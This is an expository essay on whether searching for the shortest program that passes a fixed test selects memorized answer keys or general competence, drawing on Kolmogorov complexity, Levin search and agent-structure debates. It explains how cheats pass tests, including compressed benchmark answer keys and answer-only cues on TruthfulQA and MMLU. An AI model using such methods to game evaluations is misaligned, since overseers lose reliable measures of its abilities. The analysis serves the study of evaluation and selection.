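# Does a search for simple programs select memorized answers or general competence?

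## Programs, priors and a fixed test

Program search produces software without anyone having to write it. A computer generates candidate programs in some order, runs each one against a test, and keeps one that passes. In the extreme case, a thought experiment about artificial intelligence, the computer runs through all programs from the shortest up and keeps the first that passes a test of general ability.

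At this point, we know only that the winning program passed the test. It may be competent at everything the test's author had in mind, or it may just print stored answers and fail every question the test left out.

### Intelligence by enumeration

*A Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2004) describes both the whole experiment and the worry about it. Dobrev defines AI as a program that copes no worse than a human in an arbitrary "world", meaning anything that takes in the program's output and sends information back, step by step. His test consists of several artificial worlds. A candidate gets time to learn in each world and must then do well there, for instance by winning at least nine times for every loss over the next hundred steps. A computer can check all programs in order of length until one passes. Dobrev calls this procedure useless in practice because there are far too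 many programs to check.

Dobrev also recognizes that programs other than AI would pass. For any finite set of worlds, some program copes with exactly those worlds and no others, much as some students pass an exam by memorizing the problems. He calls such students and programs "crammers". He argues that if the worlds are numerous and varied enough, the shortest program that passes will be AI, because a crammer "will be more complicated". He does not estimate how many worlds would be enough.

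Similar proposals turn up on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In *What could one do with truly unlimited computational power*, Yitz (2020) imagined a laptop that runs any program at any finite speed and asked readers what they would do with it. One reader wanted the shortest algorithm that gives near-perfect results on every machine-learning challenge. Another proposed running all programs shorter than some length X, each for a time Y, and keeping the one whose outputs come closest to the given ones. Unlike the first rule, the second doesn't favor shorter programs among those under the cap. Once X leaves room for a program that stores the given outputs, a better program can only tie with it.

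A fixed test gives a search a precise goal. The LessWrong post *Asking Precise Questions* describes an imaginary box that takes a scoring program and looks for an input with a high score. A user can't ask the box for a program that plays Go well, because "well" is not a scoring program. The user can ask for a program that beats a particular Go AI, even with a nine-stone handicap. That request is precise, but beating one AI is not the same as playing Go well.

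*The Omega Device*, an undated and tongue-in-cheek set of slides on an MIT website, describes another program the search might select. The shortest program that does X might be the instruction "search for shortest program that does X", which is a copy of the search with the test inside it. The slides recommend changing the coding scheme so that tests are hard to compress and an AI is relatively easy to write. That advice makes sense only if the outcome depends on the language used to measure length, so length needs a definition.

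### Length in bits

A program is a string of zeros and ones. What it does depends on the machine that reads it, so we can only define a program's length relative to a reference computer, which is a fixed universal machine, meaning one that can imitate any other. A program's description length is the number of bits in the program when written for that machine. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidate programs. At 1,000 bits, about the size of a two-line text message, that number has 302 digits.

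The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x on the reference computer. Hutter, in *Algorithmic complexity*, compares two strings of 32 digits. One alternates 0 and 1, so "16 repetitions of 01" describes it completely. The other has no visible pattern, so presumably the shortest way to describe it is to write it out. Regularity in a string makes a short program possible, including when the string is a list of test answers.

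Changing the reference computer changes K(x), but only within limits. Roos gives a short proof in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*. An interpreter that makes machine U behave like machine V is placed in front of the shortest program for x on V, and the combined program prints x on U. The complexity of x on U therefore exceeds its complexity on V by at most the length of the interpreter, a constant that does not depend on x. This constant hardly matters when the test is huge, but when the test is tiny it can determine whether the search selects memorized answers or general competence.

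A prior is a rule that gives each program a weight before any test results are known. The length-based prior gives a program of L bits the weight 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. The weight is also the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Theorists choose reference computers on which no program is the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to no more than one.

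Many different programs print the same string x, and the encyclopedia article *Algorithmic probability* adds up their weights. The total is at least 2^-K(x), because the shortest program, of length K(x), contributes that much alone. A theorem Leonid Levin published in 1974 shows that the total is also at most a constant times 2^-K(x). The longer programs, however many there are, can therefore raise the total by no more than a constant factor. So keeping the shortest program and drawing one at random by weight are more similar than they look.

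A search that runs programs in order of length has to limit the time it gives each one, because some programs never stop. No general method can identify all of these programs in advance, and for the same reason no program can compute K(x) for every x.

Levin search, introduced in 1973, gives shorter programs more running time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes it as a series of rounds with a time budget t of 2 steps, then 4, then 8 and so on. In each round, every program whose length L is at most the base-2 logarithm of t runs for t × 2^-L steps, so each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. The search stops when it verifies an answer from one of the programs. If a program of L bits needs T steps, including checking, the search finds an answer in fewer than 2^(L+1) × T steps. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this limit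 is about 2.1 billion steps. In effect, the search ranks programs by their length plus the base-2 logarithm of their running time. This sum is called the Levin cost, or Kt, and one more bit of length raises it as much as doubling the running time does.

### An addition test with five questions

Suppose the test is meant to find a program that can add whole numbers, and consists of five questions: 2+3, 4+1, 7+5, 6+6 and 9+8. The right answers are 5, 5, 12, 12 and 17. Here is a program that passes:

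```
read a, b
print a + b
```

And here is another:

```
read a, b
print the entry for (a, b) in this list:
(2,3): 5   (4,1): 5   (7,5): 12   (6,6): 12   (9,8): 17
```

A third program also passes, giving the same answers as the other two on all five test questions. It has the same two lines as the first, but it runs the sum through an eight-bit counter, which restarts from zero after 255.

| Program | The five test questions | 20 + 22 | 200 + 100 |
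|---|---|---|---|
| Addition rule | all correct | 42 | 300 |
| Five-row list | all correct | no entry | no entry |
| Eight-bit counter | all correct | 42 | 44 |

The first is a general program, which answers correctly across the whole range of questions the test was meant to sample. The second is a lookup table, which retrieves a stored answer to each listed question instead of working it out. The second and third are both cheats. A cheat, which need not involve any intent, is a program that passes the fixed test by a method that fails on other questions of the same kind.

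As written, the rule is shorter than the list, but it is short because the language already contains a plus sign. On a reference computer without an addition instruction, the program would have to spell out how to carry digits, and for a test this small the list might well be shorter. The interpreter constant accounts for this dependence on the reference computer.

Both definitions depend on the intended range. If the test's author cared only about sums of two single digits, there would be a hundred possible questions, and a table with all hundred rows would be a general program. A general program can also contain a table as one of its parts. Schoolchildren, for example, memorize the single-digit sums and learn a rule for carrying, and together these let them add numbers of any size.

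In *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, Dobrev (2018) uses two scores to distinguish a program that has memorized answers from a generally competent one. His revised test has 1,000 worlds, each a small simulated computer with fixed behaviour. The candidate plays up to 1,000 games of up to 1,000 moves in each world, scoring 1 for a win and one half for a draw. Its average score over these worlds is its Local IQ, and Dobrev counts anything above 0.7 as AI. Global IQ is the average over all the worlds that could have been in the test, weighted by their probability, so a program that has memorized answers for the 1,000 test worlds has a high Local IQ but a low Global IQ. No computer could calculate Global IQ, because there are too many possible worlds.

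Dobrev applies the same reasoning to chess. If a program always answers the same moves in the same way, anyone who has beaten it once can beat it again by replaying the game. The request for a program that beats one particular Go AI has the same weakness if that AI is predictable. His remedy is to test any program suspected of memorizing answers on another 1,000 worlds, and on more if necessary. That would expose most such programs, but it abandons the thought experiment's premise that the test stays the same for every program tried.

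A fixed test has n questions, and each correct answer takes r bits to store. The answer key, which lists all the correct answers, then takes up at most n × r bits. The shortest general program is g bits long. In the addition test, n is 5, and r is also 5 if every answer lies between 0 and 18, so the key takes up at most 25 bits. A thousand yes-or-no questions have a key of at most 1,000 bits. In Dobrev's second test, the moves count as answers, and there can be as many as a billion of them.

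### What passing leaves open

Researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is, study whether a system that behaves like an agent also has the internal structure of one. According to *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the idea, Scott Garrabrant posed the question in a 2019 post, and John Wentworth later popularized it and offered a bounty for progress. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, takes an agent's structure to have three parts: a model of the world, a module that plans, and a representation of what the agent values.

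Altair's set-up is close to Dobrev's. It runs each of a large class of policies (rules for turning observations into actions) in many environments and discards those that perform badly. Giant lookup tables survive this filter, because for any policy that performs well there could be a table that lists the same actions. One remedy Altair suggests is to cap description length. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations that might occur, so with two possible observations per step, a hundred steps require about 10^30 rows. The cap can't be too low, though, or it will exclude the agents too. The other remedy is to require good performance in a wider class of environments, where a finite table doesn't have enough rows.

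According to *Behavior versus structure*, a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs need not do so on others, but an agent-like structure implies that it will. Researchers who worry about what an AI system will do in unfamiliar conditions therefore want to know which structure a given selection process favours. Altair notes that many arguments about dangerous models rest on informal counts of how many models of each kind would pass selection, and hopes to replace them with theorems.

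A finite number of checks cannot alone show whether a program computes a function or looks up stored answers. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* illustrates this with a black box that appears to compute some function. A table could have given every answer the box has given so far. Information about the program's length helps, because a program that computes the function stays the same size however many questions one asks, while a table has to grow. If the program in the box is too short to hold a table of everything it has answered, it isn't a table. It could still be computing a different function that agrees on the questions asked, as the eight-bit counter does.

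One commenter on that post doubted that the distinction matters, because calculating a function is a very good way of compressing its table. The reply was that a finite table must have no entry for some inputs if there are more possible inputs than rows, so a difference in structure eventually leads to a difference in behaviour. The commenter accepted this but maintained that most predictions require knowing which algorithm the system uses, and that "table or no table" is too coarse. That seems right, and it is a reason to define cheats by where they fail rather than by how they work inside.

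Whether Dobrev's crammer is "more complicated" than an AI depends first on the length of the answer key and on g, the length of the shortest general program. The key grows with the number of questions and is shorter if the answers follow a pattern. If the key is only a few thousand bits long and g is a million bits, a preference for short programs will select the crammer. The weight that the search gives to running time can also change the result, since looking up an answer is often much faster than working it out.

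What the test requires matters just as much, and Altair gives an example of a problem that measuring program length would not fix. If every maze in the test has no loops, a policy of always following the left-hand wall reaches the exit every time. This policy is short and contains no lookup table. It would still pass if the test added another million loop-free mazes, but it can circle forever in a maze that has loops.

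## How short a memorized answer key can be

A program that follows the left-hand wall solves every loop-free maze without storing anything about any particular maze. Few tests have a trick that works this well, so most programs that cheat have to store some information about the answers. Storing it in a table of questions and answers, the obvious method, wastes most of the table's bits.

### A table that includes the questions

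*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* sets a lower limit on the size of a lookup table. The post counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every question and every answer and searches through them when it receives a question. These representations can be short codewords, provided the program can tell where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality then requires the sum of 2^-l_i over all the codewords to be at most 1, where l_i is the length of codeword i in bits. Once the sum reaches 1, shortening one codeword requires lengthening at least one other.

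Suppose the table has N cells, counting questions and answers alike, and entry i fills n_i of them. The shortest code that obeys the inequality gives entry i a codeword of log2(N/n_i) bits, so the whole table takes at least

sum over i of n_i × log2(N/n_i) bits.

A table of 100 distinct questions and 100 distinct answers has 200 entries, each appearing once. Each codeword therefore takes log2(200), or about 7.64 bits, and the table takes about 1,529 bits. This total excludes the code that searches the table and translates the codewords.

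If the same 100 questions have yes-or-no answers, split evenly, the limit drops to 964 bits. The questions account for 764 of those bits, although the answers alone would fit in 100 bits.

### Leaving the questions out

If the questions always come in the same order, the program can count them and read the answers from a bare list of n × r bits. The yes-or-no test needs 100 bits. For the test with 100 distinct answers, the program only has to store their order, which takes log2(100!), or about 525 bits. Like the post's limit, this figure leaves out the bits needed to spell out the answers themselves.

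A program doesn't have to recognize each question to answer it correctly, even when the questions arrive in a random order. It can use a static retrieval structure, which returns the right value for every item on a given list and may return anything for other items. *Fast Succinct Retrieval and Approximate Membership using Ribbon* (Dillinger, Hübschle-Schneider and colleagues, 2021) explains the usual method. A hash function, which turns any text into random-looking numbers, picks out positions in a stored string of bits. For a yes-or-no question, the program adds up the bits at those positions and answers yes if the sum is odd. Whoever builds the structure chooses the bits so that every listed question gets its correct answer, which means solving a system of linear equations, one per question.

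For example, suppose questions A, B and C have the answers yes, no and yes. The hash function sends A to positions 1 and 2, B to positions 2 and 3, and C to all three. The stored string 100 then gives the right answers, because the bits at those positions sum to 1, 0 and 1. Three bits hold three answers, and the program doesn't store any part of the questions. A fourth question that hashes to positions 1 and 3 also gets a yes, whether or not that is correct.

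The equations may have no solution. *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance of a solution at about 0.289 when there are as many stored bits as questions and the hash function is fully random. The builder can therefore expect to try three or four hash functions, and recording which one worked takes only a few bits. The resulting program is slow because it has to read about half of the stored string to answer one question, but that doesn't matter in a search that selects only for length.

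Engineers usually use more space to get faster answers. One older method, minimal perfect hashing, gives each listed question its own slot and uses about 1.44 extra bits per question (Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2025, *Static Retrieval Revisited*). Dillinger and colleagues built a fast structure whose extra space is well below 1% of n × r. Hu and colleagues proved that, for long answers, some tradeoff between speed and space is unavoidable. None of this changes the total much, so a program that cheats on a shuffled test needs roughly n × r bits for the answers, plus a fixed amount for the rest of its code.

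A memorized answer key takes less space when some answers are much more common than others. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a list of web addresses, of which 95% are good, 4% are AI slop and 1% are phishing. Storing these labels takes about 0.32 bits per address, compared with 1.58 if the three labels were equally common. The 0.32 figure is the entropy of the labels, which is the average number of bits per label under the best possible code.

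The method in *Consensus for Compressed Static Functions* (Rosch and Ziegler, 2026) gets arbitrarily close to the entropy, but its construction time rises steeply as it does. It uses a hash function's outputs as the answers and searches for seeds (numbers that set the function's behaviour) that make those outputs correct. In principle, a single seed could encode the answers to a whole test. For a patternless key of n × r bits, about one seed in 2^(n × r) produces the right answers, so writing that seed down takes about as many bits as the key. Rosch and Ziegler make the search feasible by splitting it into small tasks.

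The post's limit doesn't apply to these programs, because its definition of a lookup table requires a stored representation of each question. Yet they have memorized every answer and can only guess on questions outside the test. So showing that a program is too short to be a lookup table doesn't rule out memorization. Suppose a million-bit program answers yes-or-no questions, half of them with yes. By the post's formula, about 53,500 correct answers rule out a table, but a retrieval structure of the same length could answer about a million. A commenter raised the possibility of hashing the questions and suggested counting distinct outputs instead, but yes-or-no questions have only two.

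### Patterns in the answers

A key of n × r bits is enough even if someone chose the answers by tossing a coin, and such answers almost never have a much shorter key. For n yes-or-no questions, there are 2^n possible keys but fewer than 2^(n-20) programs shorter than n - 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million keys can be shortened by more than 20 bits. But test authors don't choose answers by tossing coins, and a cheat can use any pattern in their answers to shorten the key.

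Sometimes the pattern comes from the software that produced the test. Suppose an author always writes the correct option first, then shuffles the options using a random number generator with a fixed seed. If the questions come in a fixed order, a program containing the generator and the seed can work out where every correct option went. It might need only a few thousand bits for a test with a million questions, and it would fail if the seed changed.

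Other patterns are in the wording. TruthfulQA is a benchmark that checks whether language models repeat common misconceptions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on its original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A later official version has two options per question. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested six surface features of those answers, such as length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. A negation opens 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones. A logistic regression on the six features, without the questions, distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

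Such a cue saves fewer bits than its accuracy might suggest. If a rule picks the right one of two options 68.9% of the time, correcting its mistakes still takes about 0.89 bits per question. Over the benchmark's 790 questions, the rule saves about 84 bits, and the code for measuring six features would almost certainly take more than that. The shortest cheat for this test would therefore leave out the cue. On a test with 100,000 similar questions, the rule would save over 10,000 bits, which might well be more than its code takes.

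Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, looked for subtler cues. They trained a language model with about four billion parameters to pick the correct option from the options alone. It got 39% right on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options. Knowing the model's picks would by itself shorten the MMLU-Pro key by about 5,700 bits if its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. Storing four billion parameters would take far more than 5,700 bits, so a search for short programs would not select a program that included them, though a much smaller program might use some of the same patterns.

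A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question may still be using relevant knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might guess that the question was about recycling and answer it correctly, which takes some of the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

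### A rule plus a list of exceptions

Hermann and colleagues build programs that combine a rule with a list of corrections. A trained model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a retrieval structure stores just enough bits to recover the right one. If the model gives the right answer probability p, the correction ideally takes log2(1/p) bits. For example, a model that assigns a 25% probability to Ottawa being the capital of Canada needs two bits of correction, and one that assigns 100% needs none. The total length is the sum of the corrections plus the size of the model.

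On a list of web addresses labelled as phishing or good, Hermann and colleagues' structure used 0.053 bits per address, while any structure that ignored the addresses' wording would have needed at least 0.99. They point out that some overfitting, which means fitting quirks of the listed items that don't hold elsewhere, is desirable here because the structure only has to be right about the list. They also find that small and medium-sized lists usually call for a simple model, since a neural network would take up more space than it saved. A search for short programs on a fixed test likewise rewards fitting the test's quirks and penalizes large models.

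No pattern can shorten a passing program much below a certain length. This floor is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the answers given the questions, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the whole key when it receives the list of questions. Any passing program, whether a cheat or a general program, can print the key if we add a short loop that feeds it the questions one at a time. It can therefore be shorter than the floor by at most the length of that loop. As with K(x), no program can compute the floor in general, so failing to find a shorter program doesn't prove that none exists.

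### A small program that takes IQ tests

A cheat can also be a collection of narrow methods with few stored answers. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a Perl program of about 960 lines that searches a question for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify its type. For a number sequence, it checks a few familiar patterns, including arithmetic and geometric progressions and Fibonacci series. For questions that ask for a missing part of a word, it tries entries from a word list. It can't handle several other formats, including picture questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from random guessing on those.

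The program's average IQ across twelve tests was 96.27, close to the human average of 100. It scored above 100 on eight of them, but only 59 and 60 on two others. It did badly on tests of language and general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe had to retype most questions in a format it could read, and they expected it to fail any test of unfamiliar question types.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, add that the program was an undergraduate project with a list of 25,143 words, and that it took a quarter of a semester's work. The program passed tests it had not seen before, and even scored slightly better than humans on the C-test, a set of sequence puzzles that Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had generated from short programs to give intelligence tests a mathematical basis.

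The program had real rules for a few kinds of puzzle. It was a decent solver of number sequences but a poor stand-in for general intelligence, so whether it was a cheat depends on what the test was for. It was also far too long to be the shortest program that passes one test. At 30 characters per line, its code comes to about 230,000 bits, without the word list. The answer key for a test of 50 questions with ten-bit answers is 500 bits, so a search for the shortest passing program would have found one that stored the answers.

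### Benchmark keys and model files

The answer keys of widely used benchmarks are also small. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions and MMLU has 15,908 questions, all with four options. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that MMLU-Pro has 12,032. Storing each answer takes 2 bits with four options and about 3.32 bits with ten.

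| Benchmark | Questions | Options | Longest answer key needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 396 bits (50 bytes) |
| MMLU | 15,908 | 4 | 31,816 bits (4.0 kilobytes) |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 10 | 39,970 bits (5.0 kilobytes) |

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files take up 1.56 terabytes. That is about 170 million times the size of the three keys together, so the file size can't rule out memorization. Experiments are needed to find out how much a network actually stores. The file size doesn't reveal g either, since a much shorter program might have the same abilities.

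A program can match a good score without storing the whole answer key. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives a score of 93.5% on GPQA Diamond. A program that stores 181 of the answers, in 362 bits, and picks the first option for the other 17 questions would score about the same on average if the correct options are evenly spread.

### Separating the rule from the exceptions

It is hard to say where memorizing ends and computing begins in programs that mix rules and stored answers. In the comments on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, one reader called the distinction somewhat arbitrary and described a spectrum. One program might contain only a rule for checking answers and try every possibility until one fits. Another might divide its input by some number and look up the remainder in a table. The post's author replied that in a table, even a compressed one, you can say which question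 a given row belongs to. A program that squares the last digit of any whole number by looking it up in a ten-row table would still count as computing, since it is right for every input.

Retrieval structures are a problem for this criterion. In the three-question example, the first stored bit helps answer A and C, and the second helps answer all three. No part of the string belongs to a single question, yet the program only recalls stored answers. The commenter's spectrum fits this case better, and it suggests measuring how much of a program's length goes to a rule and how much to exceptions.

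Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a way to measure this in 1973, at a conference in Tallinn. His method describes a string in two parts: a set that contains the string, which serves as the rule, and the string's position in that set, which covers everything the rule leaves open. Suppose a 100-bit rule gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no answers right. The set then contains every answer key that differs from the rule's predictions in exactly 100 places. Identifying one key in the set takes about 464 bits, for a total of about 564 bits instead of 1,000.

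The Kolmogorov structure function describes this trade-off. For each limit on the number of bits used to describe the set, it gives the fewest bits needed to pick out the key from the best available set. With a limit near zero, the set must be something like all 1,000-bit keys, which leaves 1,000 bits to specify. With a limit as large as the key's Kolmogorov complexity, the set can contain the key alone, which leaves nothing to specify. Between these extremes, theorists look for the simplest set for which the two parts together are about as short as the key's shortest description. The length of that set's description is the key's sophistication. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery* (2023) recounts that a random string has high complexity but low sophistication, because it has no structure to describe.

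This definition can also count a general program as noise. The set of all keys that programs of at most g bits would print for the test's questions within 2^60 steps takes very few bits to describe, because g and the time limit specify it. If the general program is fast enough, the set contains the correct key, and picking that key out takes about g bits. If the general program is also the shortest way to produce the key, this two-part description is nearly as short as possible. The general program's whole length then counts as exceptions, and the sophistication is close to zero.

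*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) makes the more general criticism that every string with little information about the halting problem (the question of which programs eventually stop) has a flat structure function. That presumably includes any answer key that people or computers could produce in practice. *Orbits as Strong Models* (2026) also calls arbitrary sets "too generous as models" and uses a narrower class that excludes some sets nobody could find from the data. The set of keys from g-bit programs would still qualify, since a program that is certain to stop can list it.

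In practice, someone must decide in advance what can count as a rule, as Hermann and colleagues do when they choose a type of model. Even then, a short list of exceptions doesn't mean the rule is the intended one. For example, the eight-bit counter needs no exceptions to answer all five questions of the addition test.

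## Selection by length alone

Suppose a search ranks programs only by length, with a time limit too generous to matter. It returns the shortest program that passes the test. A simple argument suggests that this program will be a cheat:

1. The test has n questions, and each correct answer takes at most r bits to store.
2. A program that stores all the answers passes the test. It needs at most n × r + c bits, where c is the length of the code that retrieves the answers.
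3. The shortest general program is g bits long.
4. g is larger than n × r + c.

The search never reaches programs longer than n × r + c bits, and every general program is longer than that, so the search selects a cheat. This may not be the program that stores the answers, since a shorter cheat could exist. The first three premises only define the quantities and apply what we know about storing answers, so the conclusion depends on whether the fourth is true.

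### The crossover point

Each extra question adds up to r bits to a stored answer key and nothing to a general program. The two programs are equally long when n × r + c = g, which gives

n = (g − c) / r.

If g is a million bits and every question has four options, then r is 2 and, ignoring c, the lengths match at 500,000 questions. A retrieval code of 5,000 bits would lower this number by only 2,500. The table shows how this number varies with g and r, again ignoring c.

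| Length of the shortest general program | Yes-or-no answers | Four options | 100-bit answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 10,000 questions | 5,000 | 100 |
| 1 million bits | 1 million | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion bits | 1 billion | 500 million | 10 million |

On a smaller test, some cheat is always shorter than the general program. On a larger test, a cheat can still be shorter, because answers with a pattern take fewer than r bits each. For example, if a surface cue reduces a yes-or-no answer from 1 bit to 0.89, a million-bit general program matches the cheat's length at about 1.12 million questions instead of 1 million. In loop-free mazes, a program that follows the left-hand wall needs no extra bits per maze, so if the general maze solver is longer, it stays longer however many of these mazes are added to the test.

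The answer keys of GPQA Diamond, MMLU and MMLU-Pro take up about 72,000 bits together. A search that used all three benchmarks as its test would therefore return a program that stores the answers, unless some general program fits into about nine kilobytes. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 12.5 trillion bits. If a program with its abilities counts as general, the shortest general program can't be much longer than that. Some people believe its length is near the bottom of this wide range.

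### A short program that searches for intelligence

The LessWrong post *Does Kolmogorov Complexity Imply a Bound on Self Improving* is about whether an AI could be too simple to write a better one. A program shorter than a string's Kolmogorov complexity can't print only that string. It can print a list of all strings, including that one, but it can't pick it out.

One commenter answered that a test is enough to pick out an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the Kolmogorov complexity of AGI is therefore "really low". The commenter's search program would contain a measure of intelligence, apply it to every possible program for some number of steps, and return the best one found after a huge number of steps. It could then run that program, so the search program's length is an upper limit on g. Specifying the huge number adds little to that length. Another commenter pointed out that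 describing a machine with an astronomically large memory takes only a few bits more than describing a much smaller one.

A comment on another post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, puts the length of "the best general intelligent agent" at a few hundred lines of C code. The agent it means is a computable version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. At 30 characters per line, 300 lines come to 72,000 bits, about as much as the three benchmark keys.

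One objection in the first discussion was that no program can exactly compute the suggested measure, universal intelligence. The measure, devised by Shane Legg and Hutter, averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Those weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. The reply was that Legg had built a version that computers can run, with environments generated by random programs in a tiny programming language.

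The objector also cited the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method does well in every environment. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs. Three known answers leave about 288 quintillion functions that fit, and for any new input, each of the 19 outputs occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them. Drawing one at random therefore gives a program that passes the test but does no better than chance on new inputs. The commenter replied that the theorems assume no prior preference among environments, and that if simple environments are more likely, some programs are better than others.

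These replies make it plausible that a short program could score well on Legg's test, but not that g is small for every kind of test. Legg's environments let a program learn during the test. Another commenter in the same discussion noted that an N-bit program can produce only about 2^N outputs on its own, but many more if it can use observations. A program that has to answer chemistry questions without reading anything must contain the chemistry or be able to derive it, which makes g larger.

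### Answer keys and checking rules

A program that searches for intelligence has to contain its test. If grading the test requires an answer key, the program has to contain the key too, which takes n × r bits when the answers have no pattern. This makes it longer than a program that just stores the answers, because it also needs the code for the search. It doesn't find anything better either, because an inner search for the shortest passing program returns the same answer-storing program as the outer search.

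Other tests have answers that a short rule can check. Suppose a question asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are correct, so a program can try every pair of numbers until the product is right. If a test has 1,000 such questions with patternless 500-bit answers, the answer key takes 500,000 bits, while the program that tries every pair might take a few hundred. This program stores no answers and works for every number that has such factors, so it is a general program for this kind of question. However, it is too slow to be practical for large numbers, since it might have to try more than 10^150 possibilities for a 1,000-bit number.

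A program can recognize the right answer without having calculated it. For example, it can check two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, without knowing how to find them. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* assumes otherwise when it doubts that such programs are a separate case.

Brute force works for many tasks that seem to require intelligence. The rules of Go are short, so a program that plays out every possible continuation and picks the best move is short too, and it would play perfectly. Computers can also check formal mathematical proofs, so a short program could find a proof of any provable theorem by trying all possible proofs in order of length. For tests of such tasks, premise 4 fails once the test has more than a modest number of questions.

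A program that tries everything is general only if it can also check its answers to new questions. A factoring question contains all the information needed to do this. Dobrev's simulated worlds come without descriptions, but if a short generator with a fixed seed produced them in a fixed order, a cheating program could include the generator and the seed, as it could for shuffled answer options. It could then find each world's winning moves by trial and error and replay them, so even an answer key of a billion moves might fit in a few thousand bits.

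### Legg's theorem

One theorem seems to support a large g. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies programs that predict each bit of a sequence from the bits before it. A predictor here learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes on it. No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, because another program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. That program is only a constant number of bits longer than the predictor.

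Every predictor fails on some sequence that is about as complex as itself. A predictor that learns all sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to m bits must therefore have a complexity of at least m bits, minus a constant. Legg also constructed predictors that come close to this limit. For m = 1,000, his construction needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. Most of those bits encode how many programs of up to 1,000 bits produce output forever. The predictor uses that number to tell when it has found them all.

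Legg extended the result to agents that learn from rewards, since they also have to predict. He also showed that when m is large enough, a given system of axioms can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to m. For reasonable systems, the limit is around m = 1,000. A search that accepted only predictors with such a proof would therefore never find the most powerful ones.

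But the theorem provides little support for premise 4, because the sequences that require long predictors are almost impossible to compute. Legg showed that a single predictor of constant length eventually learns every sequence whose first t bits take fewer than 2^t steps to generate. The predictor runs all programs of up to t bits for 2^(t+1) steps each and copies the first one that matches the data. After 100 bits, that means about 6 × 10^60 steps, but a search that ranks programs only by length does not count them. A program of only a few thousand bits might therefore have general competence at predicting any sequence that people could ever generate.

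### Kosoy's conjecture

General competence may also require answering within a reasonable time. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, conjectures that AGI programs have high Levin complexity. This means that any program that produces an AGI's code must be long or take an extremely long time to run. If the conjecture is right, the time needed to search for AGI grows exponentially with the length of the AGI program. Kosoy's reasons are suggestive rather than conclusive. One is that predicting with all programs that run for at most T steps takes on the order of T × 2^T steps.

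Running time enters the Levin cost only through its logarithm, so even a computation of 2^100 years adds only about 160 bits. A commenter therefore objected that running time hardly affects the cost. That is true of computations on this scale, but a search through all million-bit programs takes at least 2^1,000,000 steps, which adds at least a million bits.

The same commenter suggested moving the search into the AGI's start-up code, so that a short program would count as the AGI and do the searching when switched on. Kosoy replied that such a program would score low on a measure of intelligence that accounts for resources, so it wouldn't count as AGI. Under this definition, the short programs that try everything are not general programs, and g might be large after all. Selection by length alone would still favor these short programs over any longer program that does the same work quickly.

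### From one program to a weighted mixture

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the study of algorithmic probability in the 1960s, proposed predicting with all programs at once. Each program starts with a weight of 2^-L, where L is its length, and is dropped if it contradicts the data. The overall prediction is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. This method, known as Solomonoff induction, is not computable, but it shows what a preference for short programs can achieve in principle.

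In 1978, Solomonoff proved a limit on the mixture's errors. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states it for the case where a program of k bits computes the true probability of each next bit. The expected sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the mixture's predictions, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most k × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 × k, plus a constant. For a program a million bits long, the limit is about 347,000 plus the constant. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity.

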